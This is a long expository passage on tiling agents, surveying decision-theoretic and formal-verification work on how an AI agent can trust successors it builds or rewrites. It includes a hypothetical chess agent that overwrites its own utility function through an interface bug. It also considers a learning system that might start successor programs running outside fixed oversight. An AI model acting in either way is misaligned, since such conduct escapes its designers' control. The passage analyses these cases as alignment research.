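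Let B be an efficient program that produces its own list of choices. Eisenstat proved, under an assumption about the agent's estimates, that for any fixed number of days the agent eventually expects to do at least as well by choosing for itself as by following B.

The proof extends the plan of following B one day at a time. The agent takes the option with the higher estimate today, so it expects no gain from taking B's option instead. Its estimate today of following B for two days is close to what it expects its estimate of that plan to be tomorrow. Tomorrow it will again take the option with the higher estimate, so it expects no gain from following B on the second day either. The same argument covers a third day, and so on.

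The assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular option it will in fact choose, even after several days of following B. This is a strong assumption, because the agent has never followed B. Logical inductors learn to predict the results of an agent's usual actions accurately, but they get no evidence about actions it never takes. A rewrite of the agent's program is usually such an action.

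Several other restrictions stand between this theorem and a useful one:

- The agent must be able to work out B's choices in advance, so B cannot depend on the inductor's future prices or on an environment that is costly to simulate. The theorem therefore violates the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.
- The number of days is fixed. With two options a day, 30 days allow more than a billion histories, and the agent's estimates have to be accurate after all of them. An agent might know that a long plan would succeed if it kept to it, yet not start because it doubts that it would keep to it every day.
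- The agent must remember its past choices. If it will forget some of them, its later estimates will rest on less information than it has now, and it has less reason to defer to them.
- Utility depends only on the agent's choices, so the model leaves out anyone who predicts them. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Eisenstat's agent learns to take both boxes, and so finds the closed one empty.

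One could try to include predictors by having the agent estimate utility conditional on its making certain choices. But a long series of choices has a tiny probability, and dividing by it magnifies small errors in the estimates. Any such theorem also fails in some environments, such as one that simulates the agent's original program and penalises whatever that program would choose. There, the agent does better by rewriting itself.

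### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent that maximises expected utility has a simple reason to keep its goals. A successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, made this precise for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain by their present standards. Such an agent will not choose to modify its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes.

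Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what the argument depends on. In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates how a modification would change its later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present utility function.

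One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, the replacement looks perfect. If it scores the future by its present function, it expects fewer rewards after the change, because its successor would no longer try to win. An agent that does not anticipate the effect on its behaviour sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may type it for no reason.

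Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that, when both conditions hold, essentially no optimal policy modifies itself in a way that matters. A designer therefore does not have to punish self-modification, and the agent can still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with faster code that behaves almost identically.

These agents calculate exact expected values over all possible futures, including everything their successors would do. The result explains why a successor should keep its predecessor's goals, but an agent with limited computing power still has to judge a successor whose actions it cannot calculate. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's percepts and utility depend on its actions in the world, not on whether it has modified itself.

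### Trust as not wanting to modify

Demski and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call fairness. They define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be earlier and later stages of a single agent, or a person and an AI system. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, since an agent might want to correct its successor's arithmetic but not change its goals.

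Some decision theories fail this test. An agent that considers only what its action will cause takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but before the prediction is made, it would rewrite itself to take only the opaque box.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed in 2009, is meant to remove the motive for such rewrites. A UDT agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Paying after the coin lands heads just loses $10, but the UDT agent still pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average.

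A policy assigns a response to every observation the agent might make. Dai proposed two versions of UDT, which differ in how much of the policy they choose at once:

- UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. At observation o, it picks the action a with the highest expected utility on the condition "I respond to o with a".
- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy. It picks the policy π with the highest expected utility on the condition "my policy is π".

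Both versions calculate expected utility from the agent's original probabilities, before it has observed anything.

A short tiling theorem shows that, in a fair environment, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the model, a self-modifying action forces certain responses at other observations. For every policy that modifies itself, there is another that looks the same from outside but contains no modifications. If the first policy has a robot solder its own circuits, the second has the robot pretend to solder them and later behave as the soldering would have made it behave. A fair environment may penalise a robot for walking east, but not for the programming language it uses or how it reaches its decisions, so the two policies have the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every policy without modifications.

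Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because it hardly involves trust. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one enormous calculation, so no earlier decision has to rely on a later one. A real agent has to do new thinking when it reaches a new situation, and the Vingean principle requires a theorem that allows for this.

### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 decides each response separately, without knowing what it will decide elsewhere, so it is closer to an agent with successors. It can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then must choose again. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout, and at the second choice it knows that it has already chosen once.

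Green is the better policy. But suppose the agent's original probabilities give only a 20 per cent chance that its other choice is green. Pressing green is then worth $2 on average and pressing red is worth $4, so UDT 1.0 presses red. It does so whenever the chance of green is below one in three. If the agent could rewire itself at the first choice to guarantee that it pressed green at the second, it would do so and collect $10. UDT 1.0 therefore does not tile in this case. It fails only because the agent can tell the two choices apart. If they looked identical, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

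The easiest remedy is to assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good on its own. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its separate decisions fit together, an assumption Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable".

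### A theorem in which the agent reasons about its own choices

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five that are more detailed. A hypothetical robot could solder its circuits on Monday so that it is certain to close a valve on Tuesday.

- **Limited self-modification.** The soldering changes exactly one other response, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot closes the valve on Tuesday anyway.
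- **Faith in joint argmax.** Suppose the robot looks for the best combination of a Monday action and a Tuesday action. It expects to do at least as well by relying on "whatever Tuesday action this search returns" as it would with the best combination it could name.
- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the Tuesday action in the best combination is also the one that looks best when it considers Tuesday alone.
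- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, though it need not know which action this will produce.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof compares soldering with the best ordinary action on Monday:

1. By fine-grained fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder on Monday and closing the valve on Tuesday.
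2. That is one combination of a Monday action without self-modification and a Tuesday action, so it is worth no more than the best such combination.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best Monday action together with whatever Tuesday action the search returns.
4. By action coordination, this is the Tuesday action that looks best on its own.
5. By knowledge of decision procedure, the robot already expects to take that action. Mentioning it adds nothing, so soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary Monday action.

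The robot relies on a general description of how it will decide, as the Vingean principle requires, so it never has to predict whether it will close the valve.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference, so an agent indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone might still do either. The agent also calculates all the expected values from its own probabilities, so it trusts itself even if those probabilities are badly wrong. A UDT agent with bad goals or bad beliefs can therefore tile, just as a losing program can in the chocolate problem.

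Demski and colleagues themselves call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect to relax them a good deal, but not entirely for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change within a finite time. Handing over to a new program changes every later response at once, so the theorem covers a robot that fixes one decision in advance but not one that replaces itself.

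Their other main criticism concerns the assumption of faith in joint argmax. The robot must either know how good the action returned by its search will be or overestimate it, though it need not know which action that is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. The assumption therefore comes close to violating the principle that the theorem was meant to satisfy.

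### Agents that can consult a perfect oracle

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which risks paradox. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a setting in which an agent can do this consistently. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output 1 with a probability above p?", even if M can consult the same oracle.

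A machine could try to defeat the oracle by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and then doing the opposite of what the oracle answers. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, saying yes half the time. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that value the rules allow either answer.

With such an oracle, an agent can treat other agents, including those as powerful as itself, as ordinary parts of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues use this to give a foundation for classical game theory, which normally lists the players separately from the rest of the world. The oracle also makes it easy to trust a successor, because the agent can query the oracle about the successor's decisions in advance. Under the Vingean principle, however, an agent will not have this ability.

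Some reflective oracles are closer to real computers than the definition suggests. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses oracles that are computable in the limit, which means a program can reach their answers by revising its guesses but can't determine when a guess is final. The paper also describes the assumption that all players use the same oracle as hard to justify. A parent and its successor could agree on an oracle more easily than unrelated agents could, but both would still have to act on guesses that might change.

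### UDT for agents that have not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues would prefer to base a tiling theorem on logical induction, which needs no oracle. But UDT works badly with logical induction, because a UDT agent judges its actions by its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything.

They hope to solve this by having UDT treat the results of its own calculations as it already treats other evidence, which it uses when doing so is to its advantage. In the earlier example of the predictor who tosses a coin, suppose that the coin is biased by an unknown amount and the agent first sees some practice tosses. After tails, the predictor might ask what the agent would have done on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. UDT 1.1 then uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor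 instead averages over all the practice tosses that the agent could have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them and pays as if the coin were fair. Treating the results of its calculations in the same way would reduce the damage done by its poor early prices.

This requires a definition of what an agent observes when it merely thinks for longer. If the observation is the inductor's complete price list for the day, the inductor has no meaningful probability for that observation, because a sentence stating the whole list is much longer than any sentence on the list.

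Eisenstat proposed a solution, called Bayesian logical induction, in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe. It assigns probabilities to these oversized sentences in such a way that the price of an ordinary statement φ today is the average of its possible prices tomorrow:

today's price of φ = the sum, over every possible price list Q, of (today's probability that tomorrow's list is Q) × (the price of φ in Q).

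The method rounds the prices so that only finitely many price lists are possible. Every price change then follows from Bayes' rule, as if the agent had learned one new fact: the day's price list.

The rule is still too weak. An inductor can satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which means assigning zero probability to every change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would allow a version of their theorem for UDT 1.0. One is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, even those too long to have ordinary prices.

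### Work since March 2025

Demski has since tried to improve the theorems by letting an agent's separate decisions communicate. This is a natural approach, since the red and green buttons cause trouble only because neither choice can inform the other. According to Demski's GitHub notes (abramdemski, 2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant after a conference talk, and the first informal proof was wrong. A manuscript called *Communication & Trust* is dated September 2025.

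In the forum post *Geometric UDT*, Demski addresses bad starting beliefs by treating the agent's hypotheses about the world as parties to a negotiation. If the negotiation fails, the agent acts on what it has observed in the usual way. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. The product is zero if any hypothesis gains nothing, so a policy that benefits only one hypothesis scores badly.

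*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, by a mathematics doctoral student who signs as Ed, weakens the assumption that Demski's group liked least. If the agent's faith in its own search is too high by at most ε, then its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε, because no later step of the proof enlarges the error. If the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results, the average error tends to zero.

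Ed gives conditions under which this works without assumptions about how the agent's responses at different observations affect each other. The agent must keep trying every combination of responses forever, though less and less often. It does not have to try an irreversible rewrite, because fairness lets it learn what the rewrite is worth by acting as if it had made it.

An average that tends to zero still allows serious errors on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever. Ed also acknowledges that the exploration-based method doesn't work for an agent that acts only once, and that a successor with its own logical inductor would need a new argument. Both limitations apply to an agent that builds one successor and then shuts down.

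### Is the Löbian obstacle still worth the effort?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work is necessary. Under Demski's forum post *seeking collaborators*, a commenter accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that rewrites all of itself on the way to superintelligence, but thought that this approach made the problem much harder. The commenter preferred to keep an upper level of the system fixed, such as its learning algorithm, and let only what it learns become powerful, which might make it easier to argue that the system will end up with the right properties.

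Demski replied that the Löbian approach had lost its appeal, because results based on probability seemed strong enough and relied on devices that looked less suspicious. Demski also thought it a mistake to demand a proof that every action is safe, and preferred to prove properties of the system as a whole and show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had gone further in this direction. It discusses how difficult it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure instead.

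Demski still expects reasoning like that of Löb's theorem to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace the theorem with Payor's lemma. The lemma states that if a theory proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, it also proves φ. If φ is "everyone cooperates", agents that cooperate when they find a proof of "if our cooperation is provable, we will cooperate" will all cooperate. The forum post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a version for probabilities, but does not yet confirm that its assumptions are reasonable.

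Demski was more pessimistic than the commenter about a fixed upper level. If nobody understands the algorithms a system learns, nobody can rule out that some part of it has started acting as an agent with its own aims, including aims about self-improvement. Showing what the system would eventually learn is not enough either, because an interesting system takes too long to get there. The commenter answered that a good enough guarantee would have to show that every such part was too limited to start improving itself, but doubted that anyone would manage to set up such training within two decades.

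The fixed level avoids one difficulty, since the system never has to approve a replacement for it. But if the part that learns can write a program and start it on another computer, that program is also a successor, and it runs without the fixed level. The proposal therefore needs either a limit on what the part that learns can build or a reason to trust what it builds.

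## Which restrictions make successors provable in practice?

Rice's theorem rules out a method that can check any program, so engineers who need a provably correct program write it in a way that makes a proof possible. An agent that writes its own successor can do the same, but it then has to do without some good programs, do extra work, or both.

### Languages in which every program halts

A programming language can guarantee halting by accepting only loops and recursive definitions that provably end. Jared Davis's theorem prover, Milawa, uses such a language. As Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, a user who defines a recursive function also names a measure and proves that it shrinks with each recursive call. For a function that searches a list, the measure is the list's length, because each call passes on a list that is one item shorter.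 A measure can be a whole number or an ordinal, and neither can decrease forever, so the function must halt.

Milawa needs this rule to stay consistent. The definition f(x) = 1 + f(x) describes a program that never halts, but as an equation it contradicts the theorem that no number equals itself plus 1.

No such language can express every program that always halts, for the same reason that a gate that requires proofs of halting rejects some of them. For example, none can express an interpreter that takes the text of any program in the same language and runs it. An agent written in such a language therefore can't fully simulate arbitrary successors written in it, though it can run them for a limited number of steps or check proofs about them.

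### Types

A type marks a value as a number, a piece of text, a list and so on. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if some operation might receive a value of the wrong type. The checker always finishes because it does not determine which parts of the program will run. Suppose a program adds a number to a piece of text, but only after finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program never reaches the addition, but an ordinary type checker rejects it anyway.

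Types can also protect a small trusted part of a program from the rest. Davis and Myreen describe a family of theorem provers in which "theorem" is a type, and only the functions that apply the rules of logic can create a value of that type. The rest of the prover can be large and full of mistakes without producing a false theorem. In HOL Light, one of these provers, the trusted part has about 400 lines. An agent could similarly make "approved successor" a type that only its proof checker can create.

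### Static analysis and model checking

Static analysis works out what a program might do without running it. To guarantee that the analysis finishes, it keeps only approximate information, such as the range of each variable. Suppose x is a sensor reading between 0 and 10, and the program computes y = x − x and opens a valve if y is above 5. The valve never opens, because y is always 0. But an analyser that tracks only ranges calculates that the difference of two numbers between 0 and 10 lies between −10 and 10, and warns that the valve might open.

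The analyser's ranges contain every value that can occur, so it never misses a real danger but may raise false alarms. This makes it a sound but incomplete gate. A better analyser would compute x − x as 0, but by Rice's theorem every sound analyser that always halts raises a false alarm about some harmless program.

Model checking avoids false alarms by examining every state that a finite system can reach. If the system can break the rule, the model checker finds a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. The number of states can make this difficult. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a single instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers and so has 2^160 possible inputs.

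Intel's engineers verify circuits by symbolic simulation. They run the circuit once with a variable in place of each input bit, so that each output is a formula covering all possible inputs. This works for most of the units that do calculations, but less well for control logic, where different parts of the circuit affect one another repeatedly. For control logic, a person has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true at every step.

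### Code that arrives with a proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the builder of a program supplies a proof that it obeys the receiver's rule and the receiver only checks the proof. Suppose that an output of 1 opens the valve, and that agent X refuses any successor that might ever output 1. A builder offers this program:

```
def Y(n):
    v = 0
    while n > 0:
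        v = v + 2
        n = n - 1
    return v
```

The builder also supplies the invariant "v is even" and short proofs of three statements:

1. v is even when the loop starts, because 0 is even.
2. If v is even before a pass through the loop, it is even afterwards, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.
3. If v is even when the loop ends, the output is not 1, because 1 is odd.

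X checks these proofs and accepts Y. The proofs cover every possible n, although X never runs the program. X also doesn't have to find the invariant, which is often the hardest part of verifying a larger program.

If the builder changes v + 2 to v + 3, the second proof fails. The new program is still harmless, and the builder can get it accepted by supplying the invariant "v is a multiple of 3". If the builder changes v + 2 to v + 1, no invariant will work, because the program outputs 1 when n is 1. X can therefore accept programs from a builder it doesn't trust at all.

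The builder has to find the proof, so X excludes every good program for which nobody finds one. But the builder can search for proofs by any method. Davis and Myreen note that many automatic solvers already produce proofs for a separate program to check, so the solver could be a huge, unreliable program running on a cluster of computers.

### A suggester and a verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide the agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester searches for actions and for proofs that those actions are good. The verifier checks each proof and lets the agent act only if the proof is valid.

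When the parent A1 considers building the child A0, it doesn't need to prove anything about A0's suggester. A1's argument starts from the fact that A0's motors move only when its proof checker receives a valid proof. This is true whatever the suggester does, so A0 can have a much cleverer suggester than A1's, whose ideas A1 could never predict. A poor suggester could make A0 useless, but it could not make a sound verifier accept a bad action. A0 can use the same design for its own successor, again with a new suggester.

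The Löbian obstacle remains, but the split confines it to the verifier and its theory.

According to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the split fails when agents act on probabilities. A valid proof stays valid however the suggester found it, but a probability can become misleading if the suggester chose the action because its probability was high. Suppose the verifier wrongly rates one in 1,000 harmful actions as almost certainly safe. A suggester that proposed harmful actions at random would rarely get one accepted, but a suggester that searched a million harmful actions for any that the verifier would accept would find about a thousand. The suggester need not be hostile, because any search for the highest estimated value tends to pick out overestimates. A1 would then have to know how A0's suggester searches, which the split was meant to make unnecessary.

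### Approving a child in a causal graph

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) works out what such an agent must prove about its surroundings. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent is one point in the graph, where it receives an observation and chooses an action. It can build a child if its action can determine which program runs at another point.

The agent has a fallback policy, which it follows when its suggester finds nothing better. It takes any other action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. A parent that reasons in theory T can approve a child that reasons in theory T′ if T proves four things:

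- The child either follows its own fallback or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
- The child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
- What T′ proves is true.
- The parent's action will actually install the child's program.

Whatever the child observes, it takes either its fallback or an action that T′ proves is no worse. What T′ proves is true, so the child does at least as well as its own fallback when averaged over the finitely many possible observations, and hence at least as well as the parent's fallback. The parent can prove this without knowing what the child will do.

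By Löb's theorem, the third condition means T′ can't be the same theory as T. Soares explains what else a parent has to know once it has a child whose theory it can trust.

The fourth condition is unrealistic, because a cosmic ray or another agent might interfere with the installation. Soares therefore replaces the second and fourth conditions with a single one:

(chance of failure × expected utility after failure) + (chance of success × expected utility of the child's fallback) ≥ expected utility of the parent's fallback.

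If the parent's fallback is worth 10, the child's is worth 12 and a failed installation is worth 0, then installing the child with a 10 per cent chance of failure has an expected value of 10.8, so the parent may go ahead. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the expected value is 9.6, which is too low because it is less than 10.

Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build and program other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove that its program will run in the robot it builds.

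These agents use probabilities, but the verifier checks only that the calculation follows from them. If the probabilities are wrong, a suggester can still find actions that look better than they are.

### Eleven proof checkers in a row

Milawa is a working chain of verifiers in which each one approves the next. It starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only the most basic steps of its logic. A user can replace this checker by a more powerful one after proving what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim:

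whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of φ, there is a proof of φ that the original checker accepts.

For example, the second checker can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. The original checker has no such rule, but it accepts "not A or A" for any A, and it can go from "A or B" and "not A or C" to "B or C". It can therefore reach the same conclusion in three lines:

1. A or B (given)
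2. not A or A
3. B or A (from lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)

The second checker has 26 shortcuts of this kind. The proof that they are all legitimate, written out in basic steps, takes up 1.7 gigabytes, including the groundwork. Later checkers allow much larger steps, and the eleventh can apply whole strategies for finding proofs. To show the difference, Davis and Myreen had the system write and check one moderately difficult proof at each level:

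| Level | What the checker adds | Time to write the proof (seconds) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | basic rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 6,238 | 31,451 |
| 3 | equality and basic functions | 2,879 | 5,323 |
| 7 | full splitting into cases | 768 | 1,874 |
| 9 | rewriting by rules without conditions | 167 | 440 |
| 10 | rewriting by rules with conditions | 65 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining strategies | 8 | 163 |

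At level 1, the attempt to write the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The whole chain contains 13,563 theorems, whose proofs take up 8.4 gigabytes.

According to Davis's page on the Kookamara website, the final theorem prover found the proofs for the earlier levels and wrote them in a form that the original checker could read. The prover was only an untrusted source of suggested proofs until the chain of verifiers had approved it.

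Löb's theorem does not stop this chain, because each checker has to prove only that its successor accepts no new theorems, not that its own logic is sound. The program that manages the checkers then accepts φ when the successor approves it, although the fidelity claim implies only that a proof of φ exists. Davis and Myreen justified this step in the stronger logic of another theorem prover, HOL4.

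Milawa's checkers get faster without getting logically stronger. An agent that improved its verifier this way would not weaken with each generation, unlike the agents in the chain from PA+3 down to PA, but its successors could never adopt a new axiom. Somebody else would also have to establish that the first agent is good, as with the agents in the chocolate problem that accept any successor no worse than themselves.

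Davis and Myreen proved that the theorem prover Milawa never outputs a false statement as proved, whatever input it receives. Their proof covers Milawa's logic, the 1,700 lines of its core program and the 8,200 lines of machine code that run it. Milawa and the software that runs it took around four person-years. They also found two minor bugs during the proof, although many careful people had read the core program.

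Davis and Myreen list what a sceptic could still doubt:

- HOL4, which checked the theorem, or the computer it ran on, might have a fault.
- Their mathematical model of the processor might not match a real one.
- The operating system might interfere with Milawa or mishandle its input and output.
- Their definitions might not express what they meant.

### An operating system that approves its own updates

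Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. A simple solution is to require a proof that each new version is safe until the next replacement, and to check that its code leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. The designers then need to verify the mechanism only once, but no later version can improve it.

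To allow changes to the mechanism, the system can instead demand a proof that the new version is safe, including any updates the new version will accept. The system must then infer from this proof that the new version is actually safe, and every later version that keeps such a mechanism must make the same kind of inference. Fallenstein and Kumar make this possible with model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism that uses a constant whose value is unspecified and decreases by one at each generation. They implemented it in HOL4 for higher-order logic (HOL), which is much stronger than PA.

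HOL cannot prove its own soundness, but it can if it also assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets below such a cardinal are enough to give HOL's statements a meaning that makes all its axioms true. Proving the soundness of this stronger system takes two such cardinals, one below the other, and each further step takes one more.

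Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t nested cardinals of this kind, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and the updates it permits behave safely for t updates. The system accepts v only with a proof in HOL of this statement:

for every t, if C(t), then Safe(t, v).

Given such a proof, Fallenstein and Kumar's principle yields:

for every t, if C(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the statement proved in HOL. But installing v uses one update, so if everything the current version accepts is safe for t updates, the current version is safe for t + 1. The extra cardinal matches the extra update, so the current version satisfies the same kind of statement that it requires of v, and each later version can repeat the argument.

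The method still assumes that C(t) holds for every t. This would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity that set theorists also study, but ordinary set theory cannot prove that one exists. By Gödel's theorem, any method of this kind must rest on an assumption stronger than the logic it justifies.

The program that produces the necessary theorems has about 1,800 lines, plus 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the principle but not the operating system. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they met difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, and that they planned to build toy agents in HOL next. They also suggested a version of HOL that could replace its own proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the old checker could prove everything the new one accepts. Their system would require only a proof that everything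 the new checker accepts is true, so its successors could become logically stronger.

### What verification has cost

Intel relied mainly on proof to check the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out calculations, and dropped most of the usual testing. This part handles more than 2,700 different basic operations. Kaivola and colleagues report that five to eight people worked on the verification at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The team was about the size of an ordinary testing team, or slightly larger.

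The design kept changing, so they ran a selection of their proofs on the current version every night and all of them every week. This took much less computing time than the usual simulations. Once someone has written the first proofs, checking a successor that resembles its predecessor could also take little computing time.

The best-known verified operating system component is the microkernel seL4, a small core that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 are verified, plus 600 lines of assembly code. The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each verified line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and a lot of new research.

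Proving that the microkernel's code meets its specification took about 20 person-years, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014). Proving that the kernel also keeps information confidential took only 40.7 person-months more. Klein and colleagues proved this for the specification, which is simpler than the code, and used the earlier proof to extend the result to the code. They estimate that proving it directly for the code would have taken at least another 20 person-years.

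### Proofs written by AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in 2013 that proofs of this kind need human guidance, but by 2026 AI agents were writing most of the proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. Unlike seL4, xv6 was written without verification in mind, and it can run on several processor cores at once.

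The proof covers the bytes of the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler. It implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their steps, and even if the power fails. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 for each line of the kernel. The agents suggested the proof and the proof checker Rocq verified it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read it. But people still planned the proof and played a large part in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

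*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, part of a guide to the verification language F\*, reports two other large programs that agents wrote together with their proofs. One is a garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, and it can replace the one in a version of the programming language OCaml. The other implements TLS 1.3, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic, and exchanges data with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Each has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof.

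Agents can also reproduce much of the older work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system in which a language model proposes proof steps and conventional tools repair the steps that the proof checker rejects. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

A better proof suggester removes much of the work of finding proofs for an agent that demands them. The agent will then reject fewer good successors whose proofs were previously too hard to find. The logical limits remain, because a better suggester does not change what the verifier's theory can prove.

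### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Three bugs in the verified part of the Core i7 reached the first manufactured chips. One got through because the specification left out a condition, and another because the circuit correctly followed a mistaken protocol. The third was in logic that the team had not yet verified. Even so, no other major part of the processor had so few bugs at that stage.

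A specification can also be correct but too weak. The theorem about xv6 limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that did nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running the system. F\*'s guide warns that agents can produce software faster than people can review it, and that somebody still has to check that "what is proven matches what is intended". A successor meant to run a power station would need a much longer specification than the one word used in the chocolate problem.

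The proofs also make assumptions about the hardware. The xv6 proof relies on a formal description of the RISC-V processor design, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and fixed a bug in that description. Even an accurate description may omit something that matters. The confidentiality proof for seL4 does not cover time, so one program might still learn another's secrets from how long operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes efforts to close this gap, which depend on new guarantees from the hardware. Sison also identifies a gap between what the kernel's proofs establish and what verified programs running on it would need to assume.

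Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks disclosed in 2018, exploited leaks of this sort in many processors, which were designed to keep secret data from programs but left traces of it in their internal memory. Intel had been verifying its execution units for years by then. Those proofs were correct, but they were about whether calculations gave the right results. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) describe in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* how they adapted the existing methods to look for leaks, and they found potential ones that nobody had known about.

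Components learned from data are even harder to verify. Neural networks usually have too many possible inputs for a checker to try them all, so it has to analyze how the network works. Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output 0. Each unit has two cases, so 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They still proved some properties of networks with 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, for example that the network advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

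Later tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that a network gives a particular picture the same label when every pixel changes slightly. They often work like the analyser that keeps only ranges, and the ranges tend to widen with each layer, causing more false alarms. For many tasks, nobody can write down the property to prove. Proving that a network recognises pedestrians would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and people train networks for this task because they have no such definition.

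An agent can avoid some of this by using learned components only in its suggester, where it needs to prove nothing about them. That works if the verifier's rule refers only to things it can check, such as which commands the program may send. It doesn't work for a rule such as "never drive towards a pedestrian", because the verifier needs a learned component to locate the pedestrians.

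## What happens when successors are tested instead of proved?

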